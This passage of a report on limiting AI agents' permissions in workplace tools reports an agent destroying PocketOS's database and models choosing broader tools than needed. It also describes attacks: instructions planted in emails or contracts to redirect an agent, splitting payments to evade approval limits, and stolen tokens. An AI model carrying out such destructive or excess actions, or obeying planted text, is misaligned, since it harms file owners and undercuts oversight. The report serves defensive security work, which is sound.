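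Method limits work less well on some other services. Gmail uses POST both to send a message and to permanently delete many at once. Services built on GraphQL, a language for querying data, typically receive both reads and deletions as POST requests to a single address, so neither the path nor the method distinguishes them. Railway's API works this way, so a rule against DELETE would not have saved PocketOS's database. An administrator needs to check how each service deletes things before relying on such a rule.

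### OpenAI's action constraints

Most platforms let a builder choose which tools an agent has, but fewer check the details of each call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they limit the available tools but by default don't authorize individual calls. With those defaults, an agent with permission to send email could send it to anyone.

OpenAI's action constraints address this gap. According to OpenAI, a constraint can limit an email action to recipients at one domain. Administrators can set similar limits across the workspace.

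Constraints limit only what the agent may ask for, not what the app returns, so they suit actions where the request contains everything that matters. A rule can check an email's recipient or a document's identifier because both are in the request. A search request contains only the search terms. Priya could forbid her agent to search for "salary", but a search for a colleague's name might still return the salary spreadsheet.

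She would do better to constrain searches to the renewals folder, if OpenAI's Drive connector lets a rule specify a folder. Constraints work only for supported apps. Even if the connector allowed this rule, it would apply only on OpenAI's platform, and someone who stole the token could use it on all 40,000 files. A constraint is therefore useful in addition to a narrow account, but doesn't replace one.

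### Write approvals

By default, OpenAI's agents ask a person before every write action, a setting called "Always ask". Depending on the app, a builder can change it to "Never ask" or choose a custom setting for particular actions. Priya might let the agent edit the tracker freely but require approval before it shares a file.

Approvals can stop an obvious mistake before it happens, which almost nothing else on this list can do once the account has write access. But they don't apply to reads, so an agent set to "Always ask" can still give an intern the salary figures without asking for approval.

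The builder also has a reason to turn approvals off, since a scheduled agent that needs approval for each write may be stuck overnight until someone is available. Choosing "Never ask" spares the builder that delay but puts the files' owners at risk.

An approval also covers only what appears in the prompt. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on an agent that needed approval for certain payments. Splitting a large payment into small ones worked every time when the policy set no limit on the total, and never when it set one. Deletions could presumably be split the same way, into batches too small to need approval.

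### How often people approve without checking

The best numbers on human approval come from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The difference suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, though the 97% figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

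Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people may well be more careful with their own company's files. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, and an office agent that asks 50 times a day would probably cause the same decline.

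Some users stop reading approval prompts or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the agent acted on automatic approval, often because the user had enabled a mode that allows everything. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

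Better approval prompts help, though they take longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny a simulated agent's actions. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

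| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

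Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows is small enough to be chance, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. Even with the best prompt, volunteers still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Someone who sees one bad request in a thousand would probably do worse.

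One remedy is to have people set rules in advance, so they face fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

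The group with rules saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but the share of overreach it blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why this group approved more, but it suggests that a rule protects people mainly when they are willing to choose "never".

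For Priya's agent, that would mean removing the delete action altogether and saving approvals for the few writes that somebody needs to consider.

### Credentials for one task at a time

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen token works. The thieves who took Drift's tokens used them for at least ten days. If each token had expired after a few minutes and the thieves had been unable to get new ones, most of their data export would have failed.

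Short-lived credentials do little to prevent damage by the agent itself. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, well within the life of any practical token. Such credentials protect a company more if they also cover only what the current task needs. The AWS guidance *Agent identity and permission management* recommends both short-lived credentials and "just-in-time" elevation, where the agent gets a powerful permission for one operation and automatically loses it afterwards. An agent that reads contracts all day would then have permission to edit the tracker only while editing it.

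The platform still needs lasting authority to request those credentials. If it holds a refresh token for Priya's account, an attacker who steals that token can keep requesting new access tokens, however quickly each one expires. Whoever controls the system that issues credentials has standing access in practice.

Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that "does not exist" in its context. This is true only if the agent can't make other software use the credential. Claude never sees the keys that Anthropic's proxy attaches, but it can still cause the proxy to send requests with them. So the platform has to withhold the whole connection during the task. Noyan also proposes rules against dangerous combinations of tools, which would help keep an agent that is allowed to read private files and send email from doing both in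 one task.

### Audience limits and access reviews

An agent's owner can reduce exposure by letting fewer people use the agent, without changing its account. OpenAI lets a builder keep a ChatGPT agent private, share it with chosen people or groups, open it to anyone in the organization with the link, or list it in the company directory. For Slack, the builder chooses a channel. Anthropic lets an administrator limit Claude to members of the organization or to people with certain roles.

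Halving the audience halves the number of person-file pairs, and it's often easier than rearranging permissions in Drive. But it doesn't stop someone outside the audience from planting text in a document the agent will read.

Access reviews catch access that an agent has gained since the last check. AWS warns against reviewing agents on the yearly schedule that companies often use for staff, because an agent's tools and permissions can change much faster. In the pattern AWS describes, an agent gets an "access denied" error, someone adds the missing permission so that the work can continue, and nobody asks whether the agent should have been attempting that action. After a year of such fixes, the account has broad access, even though there was a reason for each fix.

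According to OpenAI, its Compliance API exposes each agent's full configuration, a log of every change to it and a trace of every run. Administrators can also decide whether an app's new actions become available automatically or wait for review. But none of these records would show that a colleague shared a folder with Priya last week. For a review to be useful, someone also has to check what the account can read in Drive and who can make requests of the agent in Slack.

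Reviewers also can't tell from records alone whether an agent still needs a permission. One that the agent hasn't used for three months may be unnecessary, or the agent may need it for a quarterly report. If the removal is easy to reverse, the reviewer can take the permission away and see whether anyone complains.

### Recovery after a bad write

Trash folders, version history, delayed deletion and separate backups allow recovery when the other controls fail, provided the agent's account can't disable them.

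OpenAI advises administrators to decide how they will review, approve and roll back changes before they widely release an agent that can write to other systems. OpenAI's version history lets a builder republish an earlier version of an agent, but this restores only the agent's configuration, not the files it has changed. Someone has to know how to restore those files in Drive, and preferably test the process once on an unimportant file.

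Backups let Priya restore an overwritten contract, but they can't undo a leak, such as an intern learning someone's salary. They therefore add little protection when an agent can only read, and safety depends more on what the agent's account can access and who sees its output.

### Software that works out the smallest permission

Researchers have tried to automate least privilege so that nobody has to guess in advance which permissions an agent will need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) places a checker between the agent and its connected services. The agent starts with no permissions and submits its planned calls. The checker finds the smallest set of scopes that covers those calls, prompts the user to grant any that are missing, and blocks every call outside that set. The user can grant a scope once, for the session, or permanently.

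Finding the smallest set is harder than it sounds, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, software can use any of several scopes for 24 of the 37 available commands. MiniScope treats the choice as an optimization problem:

*Minimize the sum of cost(s) × x(s) over all scopes s, so that every planned call has at least one granted scope that permits it.*

Here x(s) is 1 if the agent gets scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(s) is the number of commands that scope permits. Suppose a task needs two calls. One scope covers the first call and permits four commands in all, another covers the second and permits three, and a third covers both but permits twelve. The counts for the two narrow scopes add up to 7, which is less than the broad scope's 12, so the checker requests the narrow pair.

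Counting commands is a crude measure of danger, since one command that deletes a mailbox does more harm than ten that read calendar settings. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its best answer is unique. If two sets of scopes cover the same task and neither contains the other, deciding which is smaller needs a person's judgment or a formula.

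Zhu and colleagues also used their method to check connectors in ChatGPT and Claude, and found six that requested more than their advertised tools needed:

| Connector | Commands that the requested scopes permit | Commands that the smallest sufficient scopes permit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
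| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's interface described its Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, but their scopes also allowed changes and deletions. A builder therefore can't tell what a token permits from the list of tools on screen. These results date from December 2025, and the vendors may have changed the scopes since.

MiniScope made tasks take only 1% to 6% longer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Having to confirm 60% of requests brings back the approval problem.

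The checker also can't restrict access more narrowly than the scopes allow. If a task needs to read one contract, the checker can grant reading and withhold deletion, but a Drive scope for reading still covers all 40,000 of Priya's files.

### Rules for each call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, go further and check the details of each call. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. It works like this:

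1. A language model reads the request and writes a first set of rules, which allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails in Slack. The model proposes rules that also allow reading email and posting to Slack.
3. A separate program, which uses logic and not a language model, determines whether the new rules allow anything the old ones didn't. They do, so the change needs approval.
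4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
5. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so the software blocks the call.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These results are for a careless user who approves every expansion. When a person reviewed the first rules and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

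The agents in the main tests ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models resist planted instructions better. Only 6.8% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it. The absolute gain from such a system will probably be smaller today, though a fixed check still has the advantage that its rules apply even when an attacker has persuaded the model to break them.

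A stricter design sets the rules once and never expands them. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a model sees the request and the tool catalog, but nothing the agent later reads. It lists the tools the task plausibly needs, and the software blocks all others. Because the model writes the list before the agent opens any email, a planted email can't influence it. But the list would also block an agent that read a to-do list and legitimately needed Slack to finish the job, unless the model had predicted that need.

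Models make mistakes when they choose permissions. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, leading commercial models correctly chose the smallest scopes for a plan only 70% to 83% of the time. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that it didn't. A more cautious model wouldn't fix this, because it would grant fewer unneeded permissions but leave out more of the needed ones.

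Removing a powerful tool is also more reliable than relying on the agent not to choose it. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models picked broad tools when a request concerned several items, even though they could have used a narrow tool repeatedly. Parkinson and colleagues found that labeling each tool with its privilege level reduced needless use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed.

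*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge authorization systems not only by the attacks they stop, but also by the tasks they wrongly block, the burden they place on users and the delay they add. The field has no agreed way to do this, which makes it hard to compare Progent's results with MiniScope's.

Neither system was built for a shared account. MiniScope assumes that the user has a right to the connected services and makes legitimate decisions about permissions. Progent derives its first rules from the user's request, so if an intern asked Priya's agent for the salary bands, it could treat opening the spreadsheet as part of the task. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that affect only the agent's written answer, so it wouldn't keep the figures out of the channel. A company with a shared agent has to protect Priya's files from the people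 who use the agent, as well as protecting those people from a misled agent.

### What official bodies advise

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the guidance recommends that organizations never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, quotes the guidance as "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

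Taken literally, the advice on low-risk tasks would rule out Priya's agent, which reads customer contracts, and much of what vendors advertise. Many companies will ignore it. The advice on reversibility is easier to follow and fits the deletion cases well.

NIST, the US standards agency, is still seeking public input. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. The paper lists existing standards that might help, including OAuth and MCP, and describes a planned practical guide with worked examples.

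The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of them and still takes comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The project page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper used "AI".) NIST has not yet published the guide that will contain its recommendations on agent permissions.

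OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranked "Identity and Privilege Abuse" third in its December 2025 list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. The entry covers agents that inherit or keep more authority than a task requires. Its remedies include short-lived permissions for a single task and a fresh authorization check for each action, which is similar to AWS's advice.

### Priya's agent, narrowed

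Priya can fix most of her agent's excess access in an afternoon, if IT helps with the first step:

1. IT creates a Google user for the agent and names someone responsible for it. The owner of the renewals folder shares it with that user as a viewer, and shares the renewals tracker as an editor.
2. The tracker's owner turns off the setting that lets editors share it with others.
3. Priya replaces her own Drive connection with the new account, then revokes the old token in her Google settings so that it doesn't remain valid.
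4. She leaves write actions on "Always ask" and adds a constraint that allows edits only to the tracker.
5. She puts a date in the calendar to check who can ask the agent and what its account can open.

Drive's scopes still bundle editing with deletion, so the contracts depend on the account's viewer role for protection. A viewer can't overwrite them or move them to the trash.

With 60 people in the channel, the agent can now expose at most 60 × 300 = 18,000 person-file pairs, compared with 2,400,000 on Priya's account. The true number is lower if some members can already open the folder. Files that the whole company can open don't add to it, because the agent gives colleagues no new access to them.

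The agent also becomes less useful:

| Request | Priya's account | Dedicated account |
|---|---|---|
| "When does this contract expire?" | Yes | Yes |
| "Mark this customer as renewed in the tracker" | Yes | Yes, after approval |
| Post the Monday list of expiring contracts | Yes, until her access changes | Yes |
| "Find the contract that someone filed in the wrong folder" | Yes, if she can open it | No |
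| "Give me everything we have on this customer" | Yes, including confidential memos | Only what is in the renewals folder |
| "Clean up the old contracts" | Yes, for files she owns | No |

Losing the last item is a benefit, but the misfiled contract and the customer briefing are losses, and colleagues used to them will complain. Some risks remain. An intern in the channel can still ask about any of the 300 contracts, and text planted in one of them could still lead the agent to misreport another or propose a bad edit to the tracker.

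The next decision about the agent's access will probably come when the agent can't find a misfiled contract. Someone could move that file into the renewals folder, which adds at most 60 person-file pairs. Sharing the folder that holds the misfiled contract with the agent's account is just as quick, but if that folder holds 2,000 files, it adds as many as 120,000 pairs.
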